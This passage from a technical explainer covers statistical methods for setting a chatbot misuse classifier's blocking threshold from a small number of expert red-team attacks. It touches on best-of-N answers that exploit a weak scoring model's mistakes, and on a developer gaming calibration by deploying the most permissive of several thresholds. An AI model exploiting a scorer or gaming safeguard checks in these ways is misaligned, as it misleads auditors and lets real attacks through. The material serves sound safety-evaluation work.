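for thresholds t up to 0.5. Here c is the miss rate at 0.5, and k controls how fast it falls as the threshold drops. The five rows of the table share the same attacks, so it would be wrong to multiply five binomial likelihoods together. The developer should instead count the attacks in each band of scores: none below 0.1, one from 0.1 to 0.2, one from 0.2 to 0.3, two from 0.3 to 0.4, three from 0.4 to 0.5, and 33 at 0.5 or above. Under the curve, the probability of a band is the difference between θ at its two ends, and the top band has probability 1 − c. The likelihood multiplies one such probability for each of the 40 attacks. It is greatest when c is 17.5% and k is about 2.45.

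The fitted miss rate at 0.4 is then 10.1%, just over the limit, so the same rule now picks 0.3. But a logistic curve, the usual S-shape, gives about 9% at 0.4, so the rule picks 0.4 again. The data are only about 1.5 times as probable under the first curve as under the logistic one, which is no basis for preferring either. With 40 runs, the choice of threshold can depend on a formula the developer picked for convenience.

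### Bayesian optimisation

When a system has several settings and each trial takes a lot of resources, a developer can use earlier results to choose which values to try next. Bayesian optimisation does this with a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes few resources to run, predicts the test results and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes the method as suited to problems with up to about 20 settings and at most a few hundred evaluations.

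Suppose the developer wants to minimise f(x), a loss that combines missed attacks and false blocks, where x is a combination of settings. The procedure starts with a few trials spread over the possible combinations. The surrogate is nearly always a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown losses at any group of combinations as jointly normal, with stronger correlations between combinations that are close together. A function called the kernel determines these correlations.

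With a single noise-free result the calculation fits on one line. Let m be the expected cost of any setting before testing and s its standard deviation. The developer tries one setting and observes a cost of y₁. For another setting x, whose cost has correlation ρ with the first, the surrogate now predicts

μ(x) = m + ρ(y₁ − m), with standard deviation σ(x) = s√(1 − ρ²)

If the prior mean cost m is 12, the prior standard deviation s is 3 and the first trial measured a cost of 10, then a close neighbour of the tested setting, with correlation ρ = 0.9, has a predicted cost of 10.2 with a standard deviation of 1.3. A more distant setting, with ρ = 0.5, has a predicted cost of 11 with a standard deviation of 2.6.

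An acquisition rule then turns these predictions into a choice of the next run. The most common rule is expected improvement, which *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) credits to a 1998 paper by Jones and colleagues. If f* is the lowest cost observed so far, the improvement from trying x is f* − f(x) when this is positive and zero otherwise. Its average under the surrogate is

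EI(x) = (f* − μ(x)) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), where z = (f* − μ(x))/σ(x)

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The first term grows as the predicted cost falls, and the second grows with uncertainty. With f* = 10, the expected improvement is 0.43 for the close neighbour and 0.61 for the distant setting. The next run goes to the distant setting, even though its predicted cost is worse, because it is more likely to turn out much better.

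The developer runs that trial, adds the result to the data, updates the surrogate and applies the acquisition rule again, repeating these steps until the budget runs out. According to Frazier, the procedure then returns either the best point evaluated or the point with the best posterior mean.

Despite its name, Bayesian optimisation gives the developer one setting. It uses a posterior over the cost at each setting to choose the runs. *Variational Bayesian Monte Carlo with Noisy Likelihoods* (Acerbi, 2020) explains a related method, variational Bayesian Monte Carlo, which uses a similar surrogate to return a whole posterior distribution over settings.

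When runs are few, the surrogate's error bars can be too narrow because they may leave out uncertainty about the kernel's parameters, such as how far apart two settings must be before their results are unrelated. Frazier lists three ways to handle these parameters: maximum likelihood, the peak of a posterior, or averaging over the whole posterior. Only averaging accounts for the uncertainty about them in the predictions.

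Noise causes a further problem. Counts from real evaluations vary from one batch to the next, so the best result observed is probably a lucky one. *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) analyses a version of expected improvement that still measures improvement against that result. After a single lucky batch, settings that are actually better can therefore seem unable to improve on it.

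### Bayesian adaptive direct search

*Practical Bayesian Optimization for Model Fitting with Bayesian Adaptive Direct Search* (Acerbi and Ma, 2017) presents an optimiser for functions that are noisy and take a moderate amount of computation to evaluate. It combines Bayesian optimisation with an older method that needs no surrogate model. In the search stage, the program fits a Gaussian process, which serves as the surrogate, to the results near the current best setting and uses it to pick the most promising points to try. If several attempts in a row bring too little improvement, the program moves to the poll stage and tests points a fixed distance away in a set of directions. It doubles that distance after a successful poll and halves it after a round with no success. Polling protects the search when the surrogate is poor, and its results help to improve the surrogate.

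When the function is noisy, the program stops comparing raw results. It ranks settings by a quantile of the surrogate's prediction,

q(x) = μ(x) + Φ⁻¹(β) σ(x), with β at least 0.5

A β above 0.5 penalises settings whose cost is still uncertain, which reduces the advantage of a lucky result. At the end, the program returns the setting with the lowest q.

Acerbi and Ma tested BADS against many other optimisers on problems from six studies in behavioural, cognitive and computational neuroscience, and report that it consistently found solutions as good as or better than the others did. Singh and Acerbi's (2023) Python version, *PyBADS*, handles up to about 20 settings.

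Acerbi and Ma use "expensive" to describe functions that take 0.1 to 10 seconds to evaluate, far less than two days of an expert's time. In noisy mode the program begins with 20 evaluations, half of the 40 expert attacks budgeted in the worked example, and by default it may use up to 500 for each setting. A developer could reasonably use it to tune a safeguard against a simulated or automated attacker, but 40 expert attacks would be too few for it to make much progress.

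### The best value and the edge of the acceptable region

All these optimisers search for the lowest point of a function, but meeting a risk limit requires finding where a function crosses a set value. In the worked example, an optimiser minimising the miss rate would move towards thresholds of 0.1 or lower and use few runs near 0.4, where it is unclear whether the miss rate is within the limit.

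Level-set estimation directly targets the crossing, where f passes through a level h. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) defines the task as sorting every setting by whether f is above or below h, with as few runs as possible. In the standard algorithm, which *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) summarises, a Gaussian process gives each setting an interval of its predicted value plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. If the whole interval lies on one side of h, the algorithm classifies the setting. Otherwise the setting stays undecided, and the algorithm chooses further runs that are likely to show which side of h the undecided settings are on.

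The 2024 paper defines the confidence of a classification as |P(f > h) − P(f < h)| and chooses the next run where this is smallest. In the worked example, the probability of being within the limit is 79% at a threshold of 0.3 and 39% at 0.4, so the confidence is 0.58 and 0.22 respectively. If each threshold needed separate attacks, the next attack should be run at 0.4.

Threshold bandits solve the same problem for a finite list of settings. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits: each setting is an "arm", each run is one pull, and the aim is to find every arm on the right side of a line. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016), measure the difficulty of a problem by

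H = Σ (|μᵢ − τ| + ε)⁻²

where μᵢ is the true rate for setting i, τ is the line, and ε is a margin within which errors don't matter. With a limit of 10% and a negligible ε, a setting that truly misses 9% of attacks adds 25 times as much to H as one that misses 5%. Most of the expense of finding a boundary therefore comes from settings very close to it, and a developer who can live with a cautious answer saves a great many runs.

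Katz and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum that a controller keeps upright using noisy camera estimates. They used a 10% limit on failures and accepted a setting only if it met the limit with more than 95% posterior probability. Testing the full grid of 441 combinations took 4.4 million simulations. Level-set estimation found most of the acceptable region after 5,000 simulations, with no false acceptances. A threshold bandit did about as well with the same number of simulations but wrongly accepted one combination.

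They then combined the two methods in what they call smoothing bandits. The estimate for each setting also uses results from neighbouring settings but gives them less weight, so ten safe runs at a neighbour count as somewhat fewer than ten at the setting itself. This version found most of the region with only 500 simulations, although by 2,000 it had wrongly accepted two combinations. Using neighbours' results is dangerous where risk changes quickly, so the full method also estimates from the data how far to rely on them. With that addition, smoothing bandits were the most efficient method on both the pendulum and the aircraft problem and kept the share of correct acceptances above 95%. But 500 runs is still more than twelve times the number available in the worked example.

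### Searching without causing harm

A trial can itself do damage. If a developer tunes a safeguard on live traffic, every bad setting tried lets real attacks through. Safe Bayesian optimisation starts from a setting already known to be safe and tries another only if the pessimistic end of the surrogate's uncertainty interval meets the safety limit. As results come in, the set of settings certified as safe grows.

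*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared safe methods with an unconstrained one on three artificial problems, 100 times each. On the hardest problem, the unconstrained method tried settings below the safety threshold 12,557 times in about 20,000 trials. The safe methods never did so on any of the three problems. On a real electric motor, though, the paper's new method broke one of its thresholds 39 times in 500 trials. Most of these violations were of soft limits on performance, and Wang and colleagues report no violation of the hard limit that protected the motor from excessive current.

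*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that every trial its algorithm chooses is safe with high probability if the unknown function has a bounded "RKHS norm", which roughly limits how sharply the function can vary. The user must supply this bound but can rarely check it. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that the algorithm has no formal guarantee in practice, whatever fixed bound the user guesses.

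In one experiment in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues found that a wrong guess at the bound led 1,338 of 10,000 searches to try an unsafe setting. But an extremely cautious guess can leave the search stuck, with no new setting it is allowed to try. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of such algorithms in practice while they depend on this bound. For a misuse safeguard, it is better to test in a closed environment, where a missed attack hurts no one, and to keep safe optimisation for adjustments that only live use can inform.

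### Why the winner looks better than it is

Every method that keeps the best result tends to overstate how good that result is. Suppose a developer tries ten settings, each with a true miss rate of 10%, and gives each its own 20 runs. One setting has a 12% chance of a clean sheet (0.9²⁰). The chance that at least one of the ten looks flawless is

1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 73%

The developer would probably announce a perfect safeguard, but it would miss an average of two of the next 20 attacks. Statisticians call this selection bias. It can happen without dishonesty, because each count is correct and the error comes from choosing the lowest.

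More runs help less than one might hope. Zero failures in 29 runs is enough to accept a single threshold, but with ten settings, at least one passes by luck 38% of the time unless the developer corrects for multiple tests. The bias is smaller in the worked example because all five thresholds share the same attacks, so their failure counts rise and fall together. Some bias remains because the rule still picks the highest threshold that happens to pass.

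*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a real tuning problem, the choice of N in best-of-N sampling. In this method, a language model writes N answers to each question and a scoring model picks the one it rates highest. A larger N helps if the scoring model is good, but with a poor scoring model it mostly finds answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes. The paper used logged answers to school mathematics problems, one per problem, to estimate the accuracy for each N. It then compared two ways to choose N. Value maximisation takes the N with the highest estimated accuracy. The cautious rule calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over N = 1 for every candidate at once, takes the N with the highest bound, and stays at N = 1 if no bound is positive.

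With the model Qwen3.5-4B and a weak scoring model called OASST, the right choice was to leave N at 1. The table gives the results over 100 repetitions for two ways of estimating accuracy, one that reweights the logged answers and one that also uses predicted accuracy. A choice counts as harmful if it lowers accuracy on separate test questions. The last column gives the gain with Skywork, a better scoring model, for which no choice was harmful.

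| Estimate and rule | Harmful choices, OASST | Mean change in accuracy, OASST | Mean change in accuracy, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, highest estimate | 77% | −0.84 points | +2.57 points |
| Reweighting, cautious rule | 1% | 0.00 points | +0.38 points |
| With predictions, highest estimate | 73% | −0.82 points | +2.91 points |
| With predictions, cautious rule | 14% | −0.19 points | +2.23 points |

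Cautious selection prevented most of the bad choices with the weak scorer, but it gave up some of the gain with the good scorer and most of the gain with plain reweighting. The losses in accuracy averaged under one point and concern mathematics rather than safety, but the same mechanism makes a threshold of 0.4 look acceptable.

The developer in this experiment had 3,973 logged answers, but for N = 256 the reweighting relied so heavily on a few rare ones that the full set carried about as much information as 25 ordinary answers. The remaining 14% of harmful choices has a related cause, because the cautious rule relies on confidence intervals that were too narrow at large N. On this model, the nominal 95% intervals had about 85% coverage at N = 256.

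### When a best fit is enough

A single best-fitting value is good enough when a wrong choice does little harm and the developer can reverse it, as with the wording of a refusal message. It is also good enough when the developer has enough data to measure the differences that matter. If the 0.8% false-block rate at a threshold of 0.4 came from 100,000 harmless exchanges, its 95% interval would be about 0.06 percentage points either side, and the developer could safely treat 0.8% as exact.

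The miss rate in the worked example fails on both counts, because letting serious attacks through is harmful and 40 runs can't separate a miss rate of 5% from one of 15%. The best-fitting threshold can still be a candidate for a fresh test. The developer could use the 40 attacks to choose 0.2 and then test it on 29 new ones, the minimum for a 10% limit, which would take 58 expert-days. If the classifier blocked all 29, the threshold would pass, and the earlier search through five thresholds would not have made the result look better than it should. But even a good classifier would have a fair chance of failing. If the true miss rate were 2.5%, as the first runs suggest, the classifier would block all 29 attacks only 48% of the time.

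## Putting a guarantee on one chosen threshold

Several methods published since 2021 use the same runs to choose a threshold and to certify it, so they don't need a fresh test. They need no prior or fitted curve, and they work even if the classifier's scores are poor. But they assume that the runs resemble future attacks and that the developer fixed the number of runs in advance.

### Learn-then-test

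Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a setting as a set of hypothesis tests. The developer first lists the candidate settings. Each one gets a null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to disprove, which here is that the setting's true risk exceeds the limit α. The developer then calculates a p-value for each candidate. For k misses in n independent runs, this is the probability of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were exactly at the limit:

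p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k)

Bin(n, α) is the number of misses in n runs that each miss with probability α. With 40 runs and a miss rate at the 10% limit, the probability of no misses is 0.9⁴⁰, or 0.015. The probability of at most one miss is 0.080, and the probability of at most two is 0.223. For the four misses at a threshold of 0.4, the corresponding probability is 0.629, and for the seven at 0.5 it is 0.958.

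A small p-value is evidence that the setting is within the limit. The third step corrects for the number of tests, since each extra test is another chance for an unsafe setting to pass by luck. Let δ be the highest acceptable probability of approving any unsafe setting, which is one minus the required confidence. The Bonferroni correction approves a setting only if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates. In the worked example, this cutoff is 0.05/5, or 0.01. Even the threshold of 0.1, which had no observed failures, has a p-value of 0.015, so the correction approves none of the five candidates.

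Passing would have required 44 clean runs, and the developer can't add the missing four after seeing the result. Adaptive tests, which allow repeated looks at the data, use a different calculation.

In the last step, the developer picks the most useful of the approved settings, for example the one with the fewest false blocks. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every approved setting is within the limit. The developer can therefore choose among them by any criterion, including one measured on the same runs, without the selection bias that affects an ordinary grid search. This protection requires more runs. With ten settings and a 10% limit, Bonferroni would require 51 clean runs per setting instead of 29.

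### Testing in a fixed order

Any attack that gets through at a threshold of 0.1 also gets through at 0.2, so the true miss rate never falls as the threshold rises. Fixed-sequence testing uses this fact, which the Bonferroni correction does not use. The developer tests the five thresholds in order, starting with the strictest, compares each p-value with the full δ of 0.05, and stops at the first failure.

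The threshold of 0.1 passes with 0.015. The threshold of 0.2 fails with 0.080, so the procedure approves 0.1 alone.

The developer doesn't need to divide by five because only one of the tests can start a run of wrong approvals. Suppose the true miss rate first exceeds 10% at a threshold of 0.3. The procedure can't approve 0.3 or anything looser unless 0.3 passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%. This argument holds for any order, provided the developer chose it without looking at the results. But a poor order can leave the developer with no approved threshold. Starting at 0.2, for example, the procedure would have stopped immediately.

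If nobody knows where the safe settings lie, the developer can start from several points and divide δ among them. With two starting points, at 0.1 and 0.3, each would get 0.025, and the procedure would still approve 0.1.

### Risk-controlling prediction sets

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) describes a slightly older method that reaches the same answer using confidence bounds. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues designed it for models that return a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses for one scan. A larger set is less likely to leave out the right answer, just as a lower blocking threshold is less likely to miss an attack. The developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the risk at every setting, then chooses the least restrictive setting where that bound and the bounds at all stricter settings are below the limit.

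In the worked example, only the threshold of 0.1 has a 95% upper bound below the 10% limit, so the method picks it. Fixed-sequence testing must give the same result here, because the upper bound is below 10% exactly when the p-value is below 0.05.

The method adds a way to handle losses that are not simply yes or no. For example, a developer might score a missed attack from 0 to 1 by how much dangerous detail the answer contained. The binomial formula then no longer applies, and Bates and colleagues compare several bounds that need only an upper limit on the loss. The simplest, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed average. With 40 runs and δ at 0.05, this margin is 19 percentage points, so even zero loss on every run fails a 10% limit. Passing would take 150 runs with zero loss. Bates and colleagues present the Hoeffding bound only as an illustration and recommend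 a tighter one by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. For yes-or-no losses, they say to always use the exact binomial bound.

A developer who relies on ready-made software should check which p-value it uses. *Risk Control*, a guide to the MAPIE software library, describes learn-then-test with a general-purpose p-value, the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula. For one miss in 40, this formula gives 0.176, while the exact calculation gives 0.080. At 90% confidence, a decision-maker would therefore approve a threshold of 0.2 using the exact p-value but reject it using Hoeffding–Bentkus.

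*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold for a cheap AI judge that compares answers and passes its uncertain cases to GPT-6, which is far more expensive. With about 100 labelled examples, choosing the threshold by its estimated accuracy carried about a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Choosing it by a lower confidence bound cut that risk to about 5%. In a live test on 570 new comparisons, thresholds chosen by the bound matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but they sent 74% of the cases to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of its fee.

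### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simpler rule with a weaker guarantee. The developer takes the highest threshold t for which

n/(n + 1) × R̂(t) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R̂(t) is the average loss observed at t and B is the largest loss that one run can produce. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a block, the condition becomes

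(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

At a threshold of 0.3, there are two misses and the left side is 3/41, or 7.3%. At 0.4, there are four misses and it is 5/41, or 12.2%. The rule therefore picks 0.3, while an ordinary grid search, which compares the observed rate with the limit without adding anything, picks 0.4.

The extra miss stands for the next real attack. Suppose the developer knew the scores of all 41 attacks, the 40 from the test and the next one, and chose the highest threshold that let through at most 10% of them. If the order of the attacks carries no information, a condition called exchangeability, the next one is equally likely to be any of the 41, so its chance of getting through is at most 10%. The developer has only 40 scores and counts the unknown one as a miss, which gives the same threshold or a stricter one. A stricter threshold never lets more attacks through, so the next attack's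 chance is still at most 10%.

*CORA* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that operate mobile phones, to limit how often they take harmful actions. The correction matters most when there are few labels, as *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) shows for a threshold meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations. With 25 labelled examples, the uncorrected threshold caught 84.8% on average over 1,000 random splits of the data, and the corrected one caught 92.2%. With 200 examples, the two catch rates were within half a percentage point of each other.

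| Threshold | Missed, out of 40 | p-value | Fixed order, δ = 0.05 | (misses + 1)/41 | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.015 | approved | 2.4% | within limit |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.080 | fails, testing stops | 4.9% | within limit |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.223 | not tested | 7.3% | within limit, chosen |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.629 | not tested | 12.2% | over limit |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.958 | not tested | 19.5% | over limit |

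### Two different guarantees

With the same 40 attacks and the same 10% limit, one method gives a threshold of 0.1 and another gives 0.3. Out of 100,000 harmless exchanges, the 0.1 threshold blocks 8,000 and the 0.3 threshold blocks 1,500. Both methods are correct, because each gives a different guarantee.

Imagine a great many developers, each with the same classifier and a fresh set of 40 expert attacks, called a calibration set. Each of them applies the rule and ends up with a threshold t̂, which has some true miss rate θ(t̂). Conformal risk control guarantees that the average of these miss rates is at most the limit:

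E[θ(t̂)] ≤ α

Learn-then-test and risk-controlling prediction sets guarantee that all but a small share of the developers are within it:

P(θ(t̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Even when the miss rate averages 10% across developers, many of them can be well above it. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026) credits Vovk with a result that can be used to calculate how many. If the developers can set the threshold at any score, and no two attacks have the same score, conformal risk control lets three of the 40 attacks through, and the developers' true miss rates follow a Beta(4, 37) distribution, whatever the classifier. The mean is 9.8%, just under the limit, but 42% of the developers are above 10%, and one in twenty is above 18%.

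The rule can also certify a threshold on very little evidence. Nine clean runs are enough for a 10% limit, because (0 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 10%, even though the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 28%.

The two guarantees differ less when the calibration set is larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 images for calibration and a 10% limit on the share of polyp tissue missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. For 40 runs, the Beta distribution gives a standard deviation of 4.6 points. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) concludes that with small calibration sets the average guarantee is no longer a relevant indicator of what a user will get.

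An average is the right target for someone who sets many thresholds and cares about total harm, such as a company that calibrates a separate filter for each of several hundred customers. The developer in the worked example releases one chatbot with one threshold, and a decision-maker who asked for 95% confidence should not accept 0.3. Like a confidence interval, even the stronger guarantee describes the procedure, not the probability that this threshold of 0.1 is safe.

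### When a stricter setting is not safer

Conformal risk control and risk-controlling prediction sets both require that the risk never rise as the setting gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues show by example that, without this condition, the expected loss under conformal risk control can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible loss. Their repair replaces each run's loss at a given setting with its highest loss at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but is useful only if the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead extends the guarantee to methods whose choice is stable when one data point is left out.

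Learn-then-test has no such requirement, and it can handle several settings at once. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for AI summaries of medical documents, uses both methods for this reason. It uses conformal risk control to choose a single threshold that limits invented statements, and learn-then-test with a fixed testing order to choose a pair of settings that limit omissions.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a system in which a stricter threshold is not reliably safer. One AI model, the generator, answers a question. A second, the verifier, scores the answer from 0 to 1 and gives feedback, and the generator revises. The system releases the first answer whose score reaches a threshold s. If no answer does so within m rounds, the system passes the question to a human expert. Cho and Sun want to release as many answers as possible while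 keeping the share of released answers that are wrong below a limit.

Raising the threshold makes the system release fewer answers, but it can also change which answer the system releases. Suppose the first answer is right and scores 0.92, and a revision is wrong and scores 0.97. At a threshold of 0.90, the system releases the right answer. At 0.95, it rejects that answer and releases the wrong revision. Allowing more rounds can raise or lower the error rate. On a set of difficult questions, allowing a second round at a threshold of 0.90 raised the error rate from 13.5% to 14.4%, while allowing ten rounds instead of one at a threshold of 1.00 lowered it from 6.3% to 1.5%.

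Cho and Sun therefore test every combination of threshold and round limit. They assign each pilot question to one of the thresholds at random, run the system until an answer passes or the rounds run out, and ask an expert to judge the answer only if it passed. If an answer passed in round 3, its judgment counts for every round limit of three or more at that threshold, but not for other thresholds, where the system might have released a different answer. They stop collecting data after a fixed number of expert judgments and compute the exact binomial p-value for each combination.

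The correction for multiple tests is a weighted form of Holm's method. Before collecting data, Cho and Sun give every combination a weight w, and the weights sum to 1. They sort the combinations by p/w and approve the next one in line if

p ≤ δ × w/W

where W is the total weight of the combinations not yet approved. Each approval shrinks W and makes the next test easier, and the first failure ends the procedure. With equal weights, the first step is the Bonferroni test. Cho and Sun reserve a third of the weight for combinations with the full number of rounds, since these release the most answers. Among the approved combinations, they choose the one with the highest estimated share of released answers.

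A test of this method used 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with three thresholds (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00), up to ten rounds, an error limit of 5% and 90% confidence. After ten rounds, 11.35% of the answers were still wrong, so releasing everything would have exceeded the limit. With 1,000 expert judgments, the method released an average of 2.50% of answers on 1,000 separate test questions. The share released rose to 11.45% with 2,000 judgments and 24.17% with 5,000, while the error rate among released answers stayed near 1.20%.

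Those averages each come from 30 repetitions, most of which either approved no combination of threshold and rounds or approved the same one. With 1,000 judgments, 27 repetitions approved no combination and sent every question to an expert. The other three approved a threshold of 1.00 with ten rounds, which released 25% of the answers. With 5,000 judgments, 29 of the 30 chose that combination. The additional judgments made approval much more likely but hardly changed which combination was best.

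It took so many judgments because only about one in eight was for the combination that eventually passed, which had a threshold of 1.00. The other two thresholds released far more answers. By the formula above, that combination needed at least 88 judgments with no errors, or 128 with one error. Forty judgments would not have been enough to approve any combination in this grid, even with a limit of 10%, because that requires 43 judgments without an error at a single threshold.

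Cho and Sun got worse results when they skipped the expert judgments and released an answer once the verifier had scored it highly several rounds in a row. Requiring five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 released 76.9% of answers, but 5.72% of those released were wrong. Requiring three consecutive perfect scores stayed within the limit but released only 1.3% of answers.

The case study's 1.20% error rate comes from only three wrong answers among 250. The exact 95% interval is 0.2% to 3.5%, though that is still below the limit. The "expert" judgments came from the benchmark's own answers and a corrected grading program, and a researcher settled the ambiguous cases. The experiment therefore tests the statistics but not how consistently real experts would judge.

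On 1,676 harder questions, the method approved no combination in any repetition with 200 to 800 judgments, although the best combination was wrong on only 1.48% of the answers it released in the calibration data. When the limit was raised to 10%, the method approved that combination in 14 of 30 repetitions with 600 judgments and 22 of 30 with 800. Cho and Sun prove that the number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between the true error rate and the limit, and that no method can improve on this rate. In their simulations, 600 judgments were enough with a margin of five percentage points, and 16,300 with a margin of one. A developer short of expert time may therefore gain more by improving the safeguard than by refining the statistics.

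### How much the threshold moves

A guarantee on the error rate doesn't make the threshold stable. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) used conformal risk control to decide when a small language model's answers to school mathematics problems were reliable enough to give, with a 10% limit on the rate of confident errors. With 50 calibration problems, the threshold averaged 0.509 over 20 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.085. With 500 problems, the standard deviation was 0.017. The rate of confident errors also varied, by 4.0 percentage points with 50 problems and 1.1 with 500, though its average was close to the limit in both cases.

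Papamichalis and colleagues point out that if scores are continuous, two teams that calibrate the same classifier on separate samples will never get exactly the same threshold. This is awkward for a regulator who repeats a developer's calibration and finds a different number. A developer could also exploit the variation. If it collected five sets of 40 attacks, applied conformal risk control to each and deployed the most permissive of the five thresholds, the true miss rate would average about 15%. An auditor who saw only the chosen calibration would find nothing wrong, because each calibration would be valid by itself. Registering the calibration set, the risk limit and the required confidence in advance prevents this.

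Papamichalis and colleagues also propose a technical remedy, in which all parties round their thresholds towards caution on a shared grid of values. Their proof requires at least 115,200 runs for two teams to agree 90% of the time and stay within five percentage points of a 10% limit. The short list of five thresholds in the worked example already has some of the same effect, since two teams choosing from it will often agree.

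Averaging can also make a threshold steadier. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the calibration runs into batches and takes a randomly weighted average of the losses in each. On answers from language models, the resulting thresholds varied less than those from ordinary conformal risk control. However, the method's correction adds one full loss divided by one more than the number of batches, rather than one more than the number of runs. With forty attacks in eight batches of five, the correction would be 1/9, or 11%, so no threshold could meet a 10% limit. With ten batches of four, it would be 1/11, or 9.1%, which is so close to the limit that a single miss would usually rule a threshold out.

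## Computing a posterior distribution over settings

A posterior gives the probability that one particular threshold, such as 0.3, keeps the miss rate within 10%, which the guarantees from learn-then-test and conformal risk control don't. To compute it, the developer has to supply a prior and, to handle several thresholds at once, an assumption about how the miss rate changes from one to the next.

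### A chosen setting and an uncertain curve

The "posterior distribution over settings" comes from uncertainty about the risk curve, which gives the true miss rate at every threshold. The name is slightly misleading because the developer chooses the setting. If we knew the curve, we could find the least restrictive acceptable threshold, which is the highest one with a miss rate of at most 10%. The results of the 40 attacks make some curves more probable than others. The probability that this threshold is 0.3, for example, is the sum of the probabilities of all the curves for which it is 0.3.

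If there is no risk limit and the developer wants the lowest loss, the same reasoning gives the probability that each setting is the best. *Embracing Ambiguity* (Long, 2025) proposes a looser version for the settings that control how randomly a language model picks its words. Because many combinations of these settings can be almost equally good, it estimates the probability that each combination's risk is within a small margin of the lowest achievable. The preprint reports its two experiments in a paragraph each, with few figures, so it illustrates the idea but is weak evidence that the method works.

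The closest established practice is in cancer medicine, where statisticians have computed posteriors of this kind since the 1990s. In the first trials of a new drug, the setting is the dose, and researchers look for the maximum tolerated dose, which is the highest one with an acceptable risk of serious side effects. They usually have to find it with about 30 to 50 patients, according to *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026).

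### The worked example by hand

With a uniform prior, k misses in 40 attacks give the posterior Beta(k + 1, 41 − k). We need the probability that this distribution puts on miss rates of 10% or less. Beta(k + 1, 41 − k) is also the distribution of the (k + 1)th smallest of 41 random numbers between 0 and 1. That number is below 0.1 exactly when at least k + 1 of the 41 are, so

P(θ ≤ 0.1) = P(Bin(41, 0.1) ≥ k + 1)

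For a threshold of 0.1, with no misses, this is 1 − 0.9⁴¹, or 0.987. For 0.2, with one miss, we also subtract the probability of exactly one success, 41 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁰ = 0.061, which leaves 0.926. The other thresholds work the same way.

| Threshold | Posterior for the miss rate | Probability of being within the limit | Probability of being the highest acceptable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Beta(1, 41) | 0.987 | 0.061 |
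| 0.2 | Beta(2, 40) | 0.926 | 0.135 |
| 0.3 | Beta(3, 39) | 0.791 | 0.399 |
| 0.4 | Beta(5, 37) | 0.392 | 0.344 |
| 0.5 | Beta(8, 34) | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The last column comes from subtraction. If 0.4 is acceptable, so is 0.3, because raising the threshold never lowers the miss rate. The probability that 0.3 is acceptable and 0.4 is not is therefore 0.791 − 0.392 = 0.399. The remaining 0.013 is the probability that the right threshold lies below 0.1. The 0.048 for 0.5 includes the possibility that a higher threshold would also be acceptable.

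The two right-hand columns are easy to confuse. A threshold of 0.1 is the most likely of the five to be acceptable, but it has only a 6% chance of being the highest acceptable one. A threshold of 0.4 has a 34% chance of being the highest acceptable one and a 61% chance of breaking the limit. No threshold has a 50% chance or more of being the highest acceptable one, so where the boundary lies is still quite uncertain after 40 attacks.

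### Why five separate posteriors don't fit together

The subtraction is exact for any risk curve that never falls as the threshold rises, but the five input probabilities are approximate because we treated each threshold as a separate problem.

Each of the five uniform priors has an average miss rate of 50%. If the miss-rate curve can't fall between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, it can have the same average at both ends only if it is flat. Together, the five priors therefore imply that the threshold makes no difference, although the misses in the data rise from 0 to 7. No sensible prior over whole curves would produce all five uniform priors.

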